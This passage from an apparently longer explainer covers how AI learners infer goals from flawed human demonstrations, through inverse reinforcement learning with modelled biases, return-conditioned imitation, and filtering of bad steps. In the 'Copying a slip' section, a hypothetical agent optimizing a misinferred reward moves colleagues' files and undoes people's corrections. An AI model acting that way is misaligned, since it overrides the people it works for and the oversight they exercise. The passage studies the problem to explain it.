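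The worst results came when only the robot knew the best route and the person had considered some routes that the robot hadn't. The average loss was then about 2.1 and the largest was 24.7, although each kind of error had only 24 trials and a few extreme ones raised the average. In one case, the person chose between two bad routes, taking the one with slightly less lava. Her route was the longest of those the robot considered and crossed the most lava, so the robot concluded that she was seeking out both distance and lava.

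Freedman and colleagues suggest that a robot should err on the side of assuming that people have many options. In their simulations, the average loss was only about 0.2 when the person had missed the best route but the robot's set included everything she had considered. Assuming more options makes the robot less likely to infer the exact opposite of what she wants, but it doesn't solve the peanut problem, where the robot goes wrong because it assumes the shopper considered an option she didn't notice.

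### Copying a slip and optimizing for it

Inside the save dialog, a clone of the office worker and an agent that has inferred the false goal both save to last year's folder. They differ when the agent can do something she never did in the recordings. If the agent earns a reward for every form in last year's folder and can move files, it has a reason to move the correctly filed forms there too, including her colleagues'. If someone in accounts moves them back, it has a reason to move them again.

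Optimizing can also turn weak evidence into consistent behavior. Suppose she had saved to last year's folder in 51% of many recordings. A clone that samples its actions would do so about half the time. A learner that assumes noisy rationality with a $\beta$ of 3 would infer a reward about 0.013 higher for last year's folder, and an agent that maximizes this reward would choose that folder every time.

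Hong and colleagues note that people usually infer a reward, instead of cloning behavior, so they can use it in new settings, and that some settings greatly amplify small differences between the inferred and true rewards. They therefore limited the error in the reward itself and did not guarantee how well an agent would perform with it. Skalse and Abate also cite a 2020 result by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell about rewards that leave out some of what a person cares about. Under certain assumptions, an agent that optimizes such a reward can produce outcomes that are arbitrarily bad by that person's standards.

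A clone can also fail in new settings, as the autopilots trained on human pilots could fail completely outside the situations in their logs. But a clone that encounters an unfamiliar screen has no goal that would make it seek out more forms to misfile. This comparison is inferred from how the two methods work, since neither group tested a clone against an agent optimizing a false goal.

The advantage reverses when the learner gets the goal right. An agent that has worked out that the amount should match the receipt will enter 1,250 even if the office worker typed 1,520 in every recording, while a clone will enter 1,520.

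## What can errors reveal about the demonstrator's limits?

A learner that allowed for habit kept rating the office worker's true goal as most likely, because habit could also explain the wrong folder. The same approach works for other limits. A demonstrator may hold false beliefs, look only a few steps ahead, overlook part of the scene or choose carelessly, and a learner can infer which description fits her while it infers what she wants. An engineer still has to supply the list of possible limits, because Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem shows that a learner can't infer it from behavior alone.

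### Temptation and false beliefs

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built a learner that allows for false beliefs and for inconsistency over time. The inconsistency comes from hyperbolic discounting, under which a reward loses much of its value over the first few steps of delay and less over later ones. A reward that is $d$ steps away keeps this share of its value:

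$$\frac{1}{1 + kd}$$

If $k$ is 1 and the steps are days, a person chooses $100 now over $110 tomorrow, because the $110 is worth only $55 to her now. She also prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but on day 30 she switches to the $100. Evans and colleagues call a person naive if she doesn't foresee such changes, and sophisticated if she does.

In one example, Alice takes the shortest path to a vegetarian café, but the path passes a donut shop and she eats there instead. Her behavior makes little sense if she wanted the café all along, because she stopped before reaching it, or if she wanted donuts all along, because another branch of the shop was closer to where she started. It makes sense if she prefers the café but is naive, meaning that she doesn't foresee giving in to temptation.

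A simplified calculation shows what her failure reveals about the café's value to her. Suppose that $k$ is 1, donuts are worth 8 to her and the café is worth $v$. From the start, the closer branch is 5 steps away, the other branch 6 and the café 8. She sets off for the café only if $v/9$ is more than $8/6$, so $v$ must be above 12. One step from the second branch, the donuts are worth $8/2 = 4$ and the café, now 3 steps away, is worth $v/4$. She gives in only if $v$ is below 16. The learner can therefore infer from her failure that $v$ is between 12 and 16. If she had walked on to the café, the learner would know only that $v$ was at least 16, with no upper limit.

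The full model also allows for noisy choices and gives each restaurant an immediate and a delayed value. It uses Bayes' rule to compare combinations of tastes, beliefs, discounting and noise. Under this model, Alice's route suggests either that her choices are very noisy or that she is naive and likes the café somewhat better than donuts.

The model represents a belief as a probability, such as an 85% chance that a noodle shop is open. If another walker takes a long route to the café, she may be avoiding the donut shop, or she may have been heading for a noodle shop that she didn't know had closed. If she knew it had closed, her route is equally likely however much she likes noodles, so it is no evidence of her taste for them. If the office worker doesn't know about the tax field, leaving it blank is uninformative for the same reason.

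Evans and colleagues also asked people to explain such routes. In one experiment, 120 people first saw the walker go to the café twice. They gave their highest ratings to explanations in which she then gave in to temptation or avoided it. In another, 71 people saw a route without that history and wrote their own explanations, which more often involved false beliefs or simple preferences.

In a third experiment, 50 people saw someone choose donuts twice and the café once. A standard model infers a preference for donuts, but 54% of the participants inferred a preference for the café, and the researchers' model gave that conclusion a probability of 59%. The closeness of these figures is limited evidence for the model, because the reported margin of 7 percentage points already includes an even split among participants, and a 95% margin for 50 people would usually be about twice as wide. The figures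 also measure different things, since 54% is the share of people who reached the conclusion and 59% is a single observer's confidence in it. Because the experiments used fictional characters, they could test only whether the model's inferences match people's, not whether the model or people infer real preferences correctly.

### Wrong beliefs about the controls

People can also be wrong about how a machine will respond to them, like the Lunar Lander players who didn't allow for gravity. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) study such errors by inferring a person's beliefs about a system's dynamics from her behavior.

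For example, suppose a person pushes a robot arm's joystick by 2 units and the arm moves 14 cm. A learner that assumes she understands the controls infers that she was aiming for a point 14 cm away. But if she thinks each unit moves the arm 5 cm, she was aiming for a point 10 cm away.

One push can't show which explanation is right, because many combinations of target and belief would produce it. But if the learner knows that she was reaching for a cup 10 cm away, it can work out that she expects the arm to move 5 cm per unit. When she later pushes by 3 units toward an unknown target, it can infer that the target is 15 cm away. Shah and colleagues similarly used known goals to learn the biases of simulated demonstrators. This method works only if her belief stays the same, but someone who sees the arm overshoot will probably adjust.

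### Drivers who ignore ice

Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, consider people who know how things work but don't attend to everything in front of them. A longtime North Dakota driver may watch for ice by default, while one from southern California may overlook it.

In their model, a driver picks a set of objects $C$ to attend to and then plans as if nothing else were on the road. The probability of picking a set is

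$$P(C \mid s) \propto \exp\Big( V(s, \pi_C) - |C| + \sum_i \lambda_i\, n_i(C) \Big)$$

$V(s, \pi_C)$ is the reward she can actually expect if she follows that plan, and $|C|$ is the number of objects in the set $C$, which stands for mental effort. $n_i(C)$ is the number of objects of type $i$ in the set, such as ice patches, cones or parked cars, and $\lambda_i$ is her bias toward attending to that type. The learner estimates these biases by watching her drive.

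The first tests took place on a small grid. Drivers earned 100 points for reaching the goal, lost 10 for hitting a cone, and lost 100 for hitting a parked car, which also ended the drive. Ice carried no penalty, but a car on it slipped sideways with probability 0.4. In one scenario, a driver with a moderate bias against noticing ice crossed one patch and avoided another, while a driver with a strong bias crossed both and risked hitting the parked cars.

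Banerjee and colleagues simulated 1,000 drivers, each with random biases between −50 and 50, and recorded 125 drives per driver across 25 scenarios. The method recovered the biases about ice and cones well but did poorly on parked cars.

The biases that would do the most damage can be the hardest to detect. Suppose a driver has a bias $\lambda$ toward noticing a type of object, where a negative value makes her less likely to notice it. If attending to an object saves her $G$ points, her odds of attending to it are roughly $e^{G - 1 + \lambda}$ to 1. For a parked car straight ahead, $G$ is close to 200, because in a crash she loses 100 points and also forfeits the 100 for reaching the goal. Even with a bias of −50, she is almost certain to notice the car. If the car is out of her way, she drives the same whether she notices it or not, so her driving doesn't reveal the bias in either case.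 She loses only 10 points for hitting a cone, so a bias of −20 is enough to make her ignore it and hit it, which the learner can see.

A standard learning method might infer that someone who drives over ice likes ice. To test this explanation, the researchers recorded 100 drives by a simulated driver who tended to overlook ice. They gave the method the true rewards for the goal, the cones and the cars, and let it add a reward for driving on ice and a separate one for ice between cones. It could also adjust how randomly it assumed the driver acted and how much it assumed she discounted future rewards.

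The best fit was still poor. The original driver crossed two patches between the cones about equally often, but the fitted driver used the first and largely avoided the second. It also drove more erratically and sometimes never reached the goal. The result shows that an invented preference can't always reproduce the effects of a limit, even with extra settings to adjust. It doesn't indicate how often the standard method fails, because Banerjee and colleagues chose this scenario to show that it can.

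The researchers then used ten real traffic scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, chosen because the driver had to yield, merge or change lanes. A trained driving program controlled one car while the other vehicles followed their recorded paths, and the researchers let the program see only one other vehicle at a time. For 215 simulated drivers, the method reliably recovered three biases about which moving vehicles to watch. It needed 80 short drives per driver, about 12 minutes in total.

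However, only the traffic was real. The simulated drivers followed the same model of attention that the learner used to interpret them, which is about as favorable a test as possible. The learner also knew the reward and was given the list of possible biases. Inferring the reward and the biases together is left to future work, as is testing on human drivers. Each simulated driver chose what to attend to only once, at the start of a drive, whereas a person who skidded on ice would start paying attention to it.

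### Foresight that changes from moment to moment

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) models a person's foresight as varying within a task. It uses recordings of 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 people overtaking cars on a simulated highway. The method trains several policies on one shared reward, each of which adds up the reward over a different number of steps. A separate network sets how much weight each policy gets in each situation.

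The table shows how often each method's top prediction matched the participant's action in episodes that the researchers had held back from training.

| Method | Pedestrians | Highway drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Standard inference with unlimited foresight | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| Mix of foresight fixed within each episode | 61.7% | 67.5% |
| Mix of foresight varies by situation | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| Behavior cloning | 68.9% | 79.4% |

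Letting foresight vary improved the predictions, but plain cloning still predicted actions best because it is trained directly to do so. The inferred goals changed much less. Rewards from the new and standard methods had average correlations of about 0.75 for pedestrians and 0.86 for drivers, not far below the correlations between repeated runs of the same method. The better predictions therefore don't establish that the new method inferred what participants wanted more accurately.

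It is also unclear how well the inferred foresight reflects what people were thinking. Anxious pedestrians had less variable foresight by this measure, but the link was no longer statistically significant after the researchers controlled for task scores. Kim, Jeong and colleagues describe the measure as a proxy and suggest testing it by putting participants under time pressure.

### Estimating each person's skill

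A learner with recordings from several people can estimate how reliable each one is. Beliaev and Pedarsani (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, do this with a method called IRLEED, which gives each demonstrator $i$ two kinds of error:

$$\pi_i(a \mid s) \propto \exp\big(\beta_i\, Q_{r + \epsilon_i}(s,a)\big)$$

Each person has a private distortion $\epsilon_i$ of the shared reward $r$, and a precision $\beta_i$ that measures reliability, as in noisy rationality. Someone who often clicks the wrong folder at random has a low $\beta_i$, while someone who consistently favors last year's folder has an $\epsilon_i$ that makes that folder look better than it is. The method fits all these quantities to the recordings and gives precise demonstrators more influence on its estimate of the shared reward.

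Beliaev and Pedarsani prove that if every demonstrator contributes equally, standard inference from the pooled recordings performs only as well as the average demonstrator. With simulated demonstrators on a grid, IRLEED improved on standard inference by about 30% on average. In Lunar Lander, the demonstrators were both imprecise and biased. When IRLEED could practice in the game, it scored 28% above the best demonstrator, while a comparable method without the skill estimates scored 32% below the best demonstrator.

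Another test of IRLEED combined recordings of an expert program with recordings of people playing two Atari games. Adding the human recordings raised IRLEED's score from 768 to 910 in Space Invaders and from 8,049 to 9,336 in Qbert, but hardly helped the comparison method. The human recordings had different colors and a different frame rate, so the test partly measured how well the methods handle mismatched data and may show little about the players' own errors.

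The same recordings can be split into a shared goal and private distortions in more than one way. A learner could explain every recording with a shared reward of zero and a different distortion for each person. Beliaev and Pedarsani discourage this with a penalty on large distortions, but can't guarantee that the method recovers the true reward. If all five colleagues mistakenly save to last year's folder, the penalty favors the wrong explanation, that they all want to, because it requires smaller distortions. The method also treats any lasting difference between people as an error, though one colleague may want something else.

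### Demonstrators who are still learning

So far, the limits have belonged to people whose abilities stay fixed, but a beginner's mistakes should become rarer. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, ask what an observer can infer from someone who improves. Their weakest assumption is that she is a no-regret learner, meaning that her average loss from not choosing the best action shrinks toward zero:

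$$\frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big( R^*(a^*) - R^*(a_t) \big) \to 0$$

An observer can find the demonstrator's best action by guessing each time that it was the one the demonstrator just took. If rewards run from 0 to 1, the observer's total loss from these guesses is at most 1 more than the demonstrator's own.

But no method can guarantee recovery of her full preferences. The proof uses the case of a person who always takes the same action. If the office worker always saves to this year's folder, she may value it at 1 and last year's at 0, or she may value both at ½. She has no regret in either case. These two reward functions are about 0.71 apart, so under at least one of them the observer's average error is at least half that distance, about 0.35, whatever it guesses. More recordings don't help, because her behavior is the same under both. The difference matters if this year's folder is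 unavailable and an agent has to decide how bad last year's would be.

The result changes if she keeps making mistakes in proportion to their cost. Suppose her estimates of the rewards converge to the truth, but she always chooses by the noisy-rationality formula. If $\beta$ is 1 and she eventually picks this year's folder 73% of the time, the difference between the folders' values is

$$\frac{1}{\beta} \ln \frac{0.73}{0.27} \approx 1$$

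Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an observer can recover the rewards, up to a constant, by averaging the demonstrator's choices in this way. The guarantee is weak for actions she rarely takes. It also requires the observer to know $\beta$, and they concede that the formula doesn't capture people's bounded rationality.

Both versions assume that she sees the reward after each action. If the accounts department filled in the blank tax field without telling her, neither version would apply, because she would have no reason to improve.

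### When irrational people reveal more

A person who sometimes picks the wrong folder can reveal more about her preferences than one who always picks the right one. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found in *Human irrationality* that many kinds of bias can have this effect, provided that the learner models the bias correctly. When a rational person would act the same way under several goals, her behavior can't show which one she has, but a biased person may act differently under each.

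They measure this with the mutual information between the goal $\theta$ and the policy $d(\theta)$ it leads to:

$$I(\theta; d(\theta)) = H(\theta) - H(\theta \mid d(\theta))$$

$H(\theta)$ is the learner's uncertainty about the goal before it sees the policy, and $H(\theta \mid d(\theta))$ is its uncertainty afterwards. A rational person always picks this year's folder over last year's, whether it is worth 1 more or 2 more, so the learner can't tell how large the difference is. With a $\beta$ of 1, a noisily rational person picks it 73% of the time if it is worth 1 more and 88% of the time if it is worth 2 more. Chan and colleagues prove that in some tasks rational behavior reveals nothing about the goal while noisy behavior reveals it completely. However, the learner needs many recordings to measure the frequencies.

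Their driving example works without random noise. A driver has to merge into traffic and may care more or less about speed. If she looks far ahead, she merges between two cars however much she cares about speed, but if she is shortsighted and cares enough about speed, she goes off the road to overtake. The simulation had four possible goals, so a learner with no information starts with an uncertainty of $\ln 4$, or about 1.386. Its uncertainty was still 1.383 after watching a driver who looked seven steps ahead, but only 0.690 after watching one who looked three steps ahead, which is about the uncertainty between two equally likely goals.

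Chan and colleagues also tested eight kinds of irrationality in 20 small random environments. Given enough recorded behavior, seven of them led to better inference than perfect rationality did, at some strength. The exception was a model of how people perceive gains and losses. The results don't show that biases usually help, because many other strengths made inference worse. The tests used only simulated people, and the learner knew the exact type and strength of each bias.

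### The cost of assuming the wrong limit

When the learner instead assumed that every simulated person was noisily rational, its inferences became so much worse that it could have done better by ignoring the behavior and keeping its initial beliefs. In one example, a shortsighted person walks to a small nearby reward because she can't see far enough to notice a larger one, and the learner concludes that the larger reward is hardly better.

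The folder example shows how observing behavior can leave a learner worse off than having no evidence. Chan and colleagues score a learner by its log loss, which is $-\ln$ of the probability it gives to the true goal. Before any recordings, the learner gave the true goal, this year's folder, a probability of 90%, for a loss of about 0.1. After three wrong saves, the learner that assumed independent errors gave it about 1 in 900, for a loss of about 6.8.

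A rough model of the bias may be enough to avoid the worst of this. In many of the simulations, a learner that knew the type of bias but not its strength did much better than one that assumed noisy rationality. So did a learner that assumed the wrong form of shortsightedness. But Chan and colleagues say the learner still needs a precise model to learn more from an irrational person than from a rational one.

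A learner can also go wrong by assuming a limit that the person doesn't have. Suppose the office worker saved to last year's folder on purpose, because her trips took place in December. The learner that allowed a 50% chance of a habit would still favor this year's folder after 30 saves. It would mistake a real preference for a habit, and more of the same recordings wouldn't correct the error.

Apparent randomness can also come from the observer's limits. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that economists often assume people choose optimally using information the observer can't see. Under standard assumptions about this hidden information, the formula for choice probabilities is the same as in noisy rationality.

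The formula alone therefore can't show whether the office worker opens her colleague's spreadsheet on one trip in ten by accident or because they shared a hotel. A learner that treats the variation as carelessness would drop the check. If it instead assumed she knew something it didn't, it would have a reason to look for how those trips differ from the others, such as in the name on the hotel booking.

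## Does discarding the bad demonstrations work?

Inferring a person's limits requires a model of how they make mistakes, and the wrong model can make a learner do worse than it would with no evidence. A simpler approach is to remove the bad material before training and have the learner imitate the rest. An engineer can remove whole recordings, segments or single steps, but removing larger pieces also discards more good behavior.

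### Whole recordings

Suppose the office worker gets 95% of her steps right and her errors are independent. The chance that a 30-step recording contains no error is $0.95^{30}$, or about 21%. An engineer who keeps only error-free recordings therefore discards about 79% of the recordings and loses about 77% of all the correct steps, just to remove the 5% of steps that were wrong.

The filter also favors short tasks. At the same error rate per step, about 60% of ten-step recordings are error-free, but fewer than 1% of 100-step recordings are. A strict filter could leave an agent with plenty of examples of renaming a file and almost none of preparing a budget.

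Sorting demonstrations by outcome keeps more data, but the outcome doesn't show whether each step was good. The office worker can open the wrong spreadsheet and still submit a valid claim. If the accounts department rejects another claim because its tax field is blank, the recording may still contain 29 good steps.

Dropping the worst demonstrations can still help. *Good in Bad (GiB)* (Sojib, Ghattas and colleagues, 2026) cites robomimic, a 2021 robotics study that used demonstrations of mixed quality from several people. Leaving out the lowest-quality ones improved the resulting policy.

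### Asking for a high return

Return-conditioning keeps all the recordings and tells the learner how well each one went. An engineer labels every recorded step with the return that followed it, meaning the total reward collected from there on. The policy then learns to predict the action from both the situation $s$ and the label $g$, by minimizing

$$\sum_{(s,a,g)} -\log \pi(a \mid s, g)$$

Return-conditioned imitation is behavior cloning with the return as an extra input. When the agent runs, the engineer sets this input to a high value to get the actions people took when things went well.

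Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, use Bayes' rule to work out what the policy becomes with unlimited data:

$$\pi(a \mid s, g) = p(a \mid s)\, \frac{P(g \mid s, a)}{P(g \mid s)}$$

Here $p(a \mid s)$ is the share of the time that the demonstrators took action $a$ in state $s$. The fraction increases this share if the action led to the requested return more often than the alternatives did.

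This can correct a mistake that most people make. Suppose 10 of 100 recorded claims have the tax field filled in, and the accounts department pays those (a return of 1) and rejects the rest (a return of 0). A clone fills in the field 10% of the time, and an agent that follows the majority never does. Under the formula, an agent asked for a return of 1 fills it in with probability $0.1 \times 1/0.1 = 1$. The correction comes from the department's decisions, which the recordings of her screen don't contain. If nobody had filled in the field, the agent would have no return of 1 to learn from.

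The idea dates from about 2019. *Critic-Guided Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes how Decision Transformer, a 2021 method, applied it to fixed sets of recordings. Decision Transformer uses the kind of neural network behind language models and labels each step with the return still to come. *RvS* (Emmons, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2021) puts such methods into a common framework, in which the label can be either a return or a situation that the recording later reached.

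### When a good result was luck

Suppose a safe action always pays 5, while a gamble pays 10 one time in ten and otherwise nothing. The demonstrators choose each half the time. An engineer who wants the best result asks for 10, and the formula gives the probability of gambling as

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.1}{0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.5 \times 0} = 1$$

The agent always gambles and averages 1, when it could have had 5 every time. All the recordings that ended with 10 were gambles, so the agent makes the same choice as the successful demonstrators, but it can't copy the luck that got them 10.

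The same thing can happen with office mistakes. If a claim without a receipt occasionally goes through unread and gets paid a day early, the fastest payments in the data will all be to people who forgot their receipts.

Keeping only the best recordings has the same weakness, and a stricter filter can produce a worse policy. In the gambling example, the top 5% of recordings are all winning gambles, so a clone of them always gambles and also averages 1. The top 55% are those gambles plus all the safe choices, so a clone of them gambles only one time in 11 and averages about 4.6.

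Asking for 5 instead of 10 would solve this particular problem, but the engineer would have to know that 5 is the most the agent can count on. In one of Brandfonbrener and colleagues' examples, no request works. Suppose a good action pays 1 nine times in ten and a bad action pays 1 one time in ten, but the demonstrators take the good action only 10% of the time. The two actions then account for equal numbers of the successes:

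$$0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.9 \times 0.1$$

An agent asked for a return of 1 picks each action half the time and averages 0.5. This is better than plain cloning, which averages 0.18, but worse than always taking the good action, which would average 0.9. Asking for 0, the only other return in the data, would give a lower average than asking for 1.

Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, studied the problem with a small gambling game and a version of Connect Four. Their Connect Four opponent plays perfectly, except that it sometimes fails to block the rightmost column. The agent can guarantee a win by playing well to the end, or it can try to stack four pieces in that column, which works only if the opponent doesn't block. A success with either strategy counts as a win in the recordings, although the quicker one usually fails.

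One remedy is to label each step with the average return of similar steps, instead of the return that happened to follow it. The gamble then gets a label of 1 and the safe action a label of 5, so asking for the highest label produces the safe action. Estimating these averages is harder than reading a return from a recording, particularly when most situations occur only once.

### What the guarantee requires

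Brandfonbrener and colleagues proved that return-conditioning comes close to the best possible policy under three conditions. Actions must have nearly predictable results, the requested return must occur often enough in the recordings, and the request must go down as the agent collects reward. With the right request, the expected shortfall is at most

$$\epsilon \left( \frac{1}{\alpha} + 3 \right) H^2$$

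where $\epsilon$ is the largest chance that an action has an unusual result, $\alpha$ is the share of recordings that achieve the requested return from a given starting point, and $H$ is the number of steps. The reward for each step lies between 0 and 1.

If nothing after the start is random, $\epsilon$ is zero and so is the shortfall. But suppose a 30-step task has a 0.1% chance of an unexpected outcome at each step, and 10% of the recordings reach the requested return. The upper limit on the shortfall is then $0.001 \times 13 \times 900 = 11.7$, out of a possible return of 30. The actual shortfall may well be much smaller, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that.

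The condition on $\alpha$ raises the same problem as error-free recordings. An engineer who asks for a perfect performance relies on perfect recordings, which become exponentially rarer as the task gets longer. Brandfonbrener and colleagues show that the number of recordings needed can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even when nothing is random. Return-conditioning does have an advantage over keeping the top few percent, because it also trains on the poor recordings and may learn from them how the task works.

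Discarding the bad demonstrations generally can't combine the good parts of different recordings into one good performance. When processing a claim, one office worker might find the right spreadsheet but save to the wrong folder, while a colleague finds the wrong spreadsheet but saves to the right folder. Each recording has a middling return, and neither shows the return of a claim with both steps right. Dynamic programming can combine the two good halves because it estimates the value of each step by working backward from the steps that can follow it.

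In one test by Brandfonbrener and colleagues, a point moves around a plane with a rewarding goal in the center, surrounded by a penalty zone. The recordings are random walks. Any walk that reaches the goal will probably spend more time in the penalty zone than at the goal, so few recordings, if any, have a positive return. The return-conditioned learners never achieved a positive return. Dynamic programming did better, both here and on most of the standard datasets they tried. The clearest exception was a set of only 25 good but not optimal human demonstrations of a pen-handling task, where Decision Transformer outperformed the dynamic-programming methods.

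### Keeping the good segments

Good-in-Bad (Sojib et al., 2026) cuts each robot demonstration into subtasks, such as picking up a mug or putting it in a drawer, and discards the subtasks that went wrong. It doesn't need a person to label them. It assumes that good demonstrations outnumber bad ones, so an unusual subtask is probably a mistake.

First, a neural network learns to summarize each moment of a recording as a list of numbers, and at the same time gives each whole recording a weight near 1 or 0. A recording gets a low weight if its actions differ from what most people do in similar situations, if it follows an unusual path, or if it ends somewhere unusual.

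Next, the method uses the recordings with high weights to estimate how each subtask is normally performed and how much it varies. It then scores every subtask in every recording by its average Mahalanobis distance from normal, which measures deviation relative to the usual spread. A 3 cm deviation therefore raises the score more where good demonstrations vary by 1 cm than where they vary by 10 cm. The engineer chooses how many of the highest-scoring subtasks to remove.

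For the simulated tasks, Sojib and colleagues combined recordings by an expert, one of the researchers, with recordings by five people who had no technical or gaming background and were not asked to make mistakes. For the real-robot task, putting broccoli in a drawer and closing it, two of the researchers recorded 40 good demonstrations and acted out 20 bad ones, because letting beginners make errors on the real arm was a safety risk. The table gives the success rates of policies trained on each version of the data.

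| Task | All recordings | Without the known bad recordings | Whole recordings filtered automatically | Segments filtered automatically |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nut onto a peg | 34% | 45% | 45% | 49% |
| Mug into a drawer | 73% | 79% | 79% | 79% |
| Coffee machine | 73% | 81% | 74% | 76% |
| Seven-part kitchen task | 79% | 77% | 87% | 87% |
| Real robot and drawer | 15% | 15% | 45% | 70% |

In simulation, filtering usually helped, but filtering out segments worked little better than filtering out whole recordings. Averaged over the four tasks, segment filtering reached 73% and whole-recording filtering 71%, a difference well within the variation between training runs. In the kitchen task, removing the recordings known to be bad worked slightly worse than keeping everything, which fits the idea that those recordings contained useful stretches.

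The strongest evidence for filtering segments instead of whole recordings comes from the real robot, which succeeded in 70% of trials with segment filtering and 45% with automatic filtering of whole recordings, over 40 trials each. But training without the recordings known to be bad gave only 15%, even though this also removes whole recordings. Saving good segments can't explain the gap between 15% and 45%, so something else about the selection must matter, and it may also have contributed to the 70%.

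Sojib and colleagues also checked whether the whole-recording stage would discard a less common method. They collected 20 demonstrations of lifting a pot by its left handle, 20 by its right handle and 20 with errors, and the stage singled out the ones with errors. But each handle appeared in a third of the recordings. The office worker's check for double payment appears in only one trip out of ten, so it would be much more likely to look like an error.

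The number of segments to remove matters too. In the peg task, 40 was best. Removing fewer left bad examples in the training data, and removing more discarded too many good ones. An engineer can find the best number by training several policies and testing them, but this takes a robot and a way to measure success.

### A value that falls at a mistake

Robot operators often miss a grasp, back off and try again. Good-in-Bad handles such retries poorly because it is designed for recordings with a fixed number of subtasks. *Beyond Monotonic Progress* (Qin, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses retries as the main source of information. In its method, ReTVL, a person marks when each correction begins. A model then learns to estimate the task's progress, on a scale from 0 to 1, from recent camera images.

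Outside the retries, the training target is simply the share of the recording that has elapsed, so a frame halfway through a successful recording gets 0.5. Near a retry this would be misleading, since time keeps passing while the gripper misses the block. There the model learns from comparisons. It should rate a moment shortly before the mistake, and a moment after the correction, above the moment when the correction begins. For a pair in which $h^+$ should have the higher value, the penalty is

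$$-w \log \sigma\!\left( \frac{V(h^+) - V(h^-)}{T} \right)$$

where $\sigma$ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1, $T$ sets how sharply the penalty reacts to the difference, and $w$ shrinks as $h^+$ gets farther from the mark. The penalty is small when the model ranks the pair correctly by a clear margin.

Behavior cloning then weights each short chunk of actions according to how much the estimated value rises over it. A chunk with an average rise gets a weight of 0.5, one two standard deviations below average gets 0, and one two standard deviations above gets 1. The movement that brings the gripper back to the block can therefore get a high weight, even though the drift away from it gets a low one.

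Qin and colleagues trained the value model on 30 marked recordings per task, then used it to weight 80 recordings of the easiest task and 200 of each of the others. They compared it with uniform weights and with a value model based on elapsed progress alone. They built the progress-based model from part of RECAP, a 2025 method for training robots from experience, but didn't test RECAP as a whole.

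| Real-robot task | Uniform weights | Weights from progress | Weights from ReTVL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a spoon | 60% | 65% | 85% |
| Stack blocks | 45% | 80% | 95% |
| Fold a towel | 50% | 65% | 80% |
| Open a drawer | 10% | 40% | 60% |

With 20 trials per cell, the gap on any one task could partly be chance, but the methods rank in the same order on all four tasks. The weights are consistent with that ranking. On held-out recordings, the progress model gave chunks that people had labeled as bad an average weight of 0.54, while ReTVL gave them 0.11.

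A value model can track overall progress very well and still miss mistakes. The model that was best at ordering moments from clean recordings rated the moment before a mistake above the retry only 9% of the time, compared with 74% for ReTVL. ReTVL's figure fell to 49% when artificial dips in the progress targets replaced the comparisons.

The method relies on value falling before a correction and rising after it. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that exploratory retries and failed corrections may not follow this pattern. The method also can't find mistakes that nobody corrected, so it would miss the blank tax field.

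### Checking single steps

Recordings of computer use divide into clicks and keystrokes, so an engineer can check each step separately. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this in *OpenCUA* for 22,625 tasks recorded on ordinary computers, with an average of 18.6 steps per task. Earlier projects had asked people for flawless demonstrations, but Wang and colleagues dropped that requirement because errors, if someone can identify them, can help teach an agent to notice and correct its own.

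Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model, compares the screenshots from before and after each step and examines the recorded action. If it judges the step incorrect or redundant, it writes down why, and training skips the step. Under the instructions, which *CUARewardBench* (2025) reproduces, a step is redundant if it is unnecessary or unrelated to the task, such as opening an irrelevant application. It is incorrect if it relates to the task but doesn't produce the expected change on the screen.

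In the expense claim, these rules would probably catch the wrong spreadsheet. They would probably miss the swapped digits, because typing 1,520 puts 1,520 on the screen, as expected. They would miss the old folder for the same reason, and the blank tax field because there is no step for the model to examine. If the office worker opens her colleague's spreadsheet to check for double payment, the model could easily label that step irrelevant, unless the task description mentions the check.

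The overall scores that Wang and colleagues report don't isolate the effect of the checking module, which they call an important driver of their results. Training on 27,000 recordings of screenshots and actions alone gave a 4.4% success rate on OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks. The full method, with about as many recordings, gave 18.5%, but it also added written reasoning to every step, among other changes.

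Even an accurate check will mostly flag correct steps when errors are rare. *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (Bu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that its checking models agreed with human annotators about 90% of the time. Suppose a check is 90% accurate on both correct and incorrect steps, and 50 of 1,000 recorded steps are wrong. It flags 45 of the wrong steps and 95 of the correct ones, so about two-thirds of the discarded steps are correct.

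This still works much better than discarding whole recordings. The remaining 860 steps contain five errors, so the error rate falls from 5% to about 0.6%, though the check also removes a tenth of the good steps. A clone that reproduced the new rate would complete 30 steps without an error about 84% of the time, up from 21%. However, the calculation assumes false alarms are scattered. If the check flags the step of looking at the colleague's spreadsheet every time, the agent loses that safeguard completely, while the average accuracy hardly changes.

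### What happens to the recovery steps

The main objection to filtering is that it also removes examples of how to recover from mistakes. This is unavoidable when whole recordings are discarded for containing errors, since a recording without errors can't show a recovery. An agent trained only on error-free recordings has no example to follow when it makes a mistake itself, such as opening the wrong spreadsheet.

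In *GUI-Reflection*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025) make this objection to agents that learn from nearly error-free recordings of phone use. They also found that training a model on interfaces can weaken its ability to notice failure. Shown screenshots from before and after an action, a general model recognized 51% of the actions that had failed. After ordinary interface training, it recognized only 22%. That training covered skills like locating buttons and reading text, so the drop isn't direct evidence about filtered demonstrations, but it does suggest that an agent won't necessarily be able to spot errors before it learns from demonstrations.

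The objection is much weaker if the filter works on single steps, because an engineer can stop training on a mistake without hiding it. Let $m_t$ be 1 if step $t$ was correct and 0 if it was wrong, and let $h_t$ be the history of everything that happened before it, mistakes included. Training then minimizes

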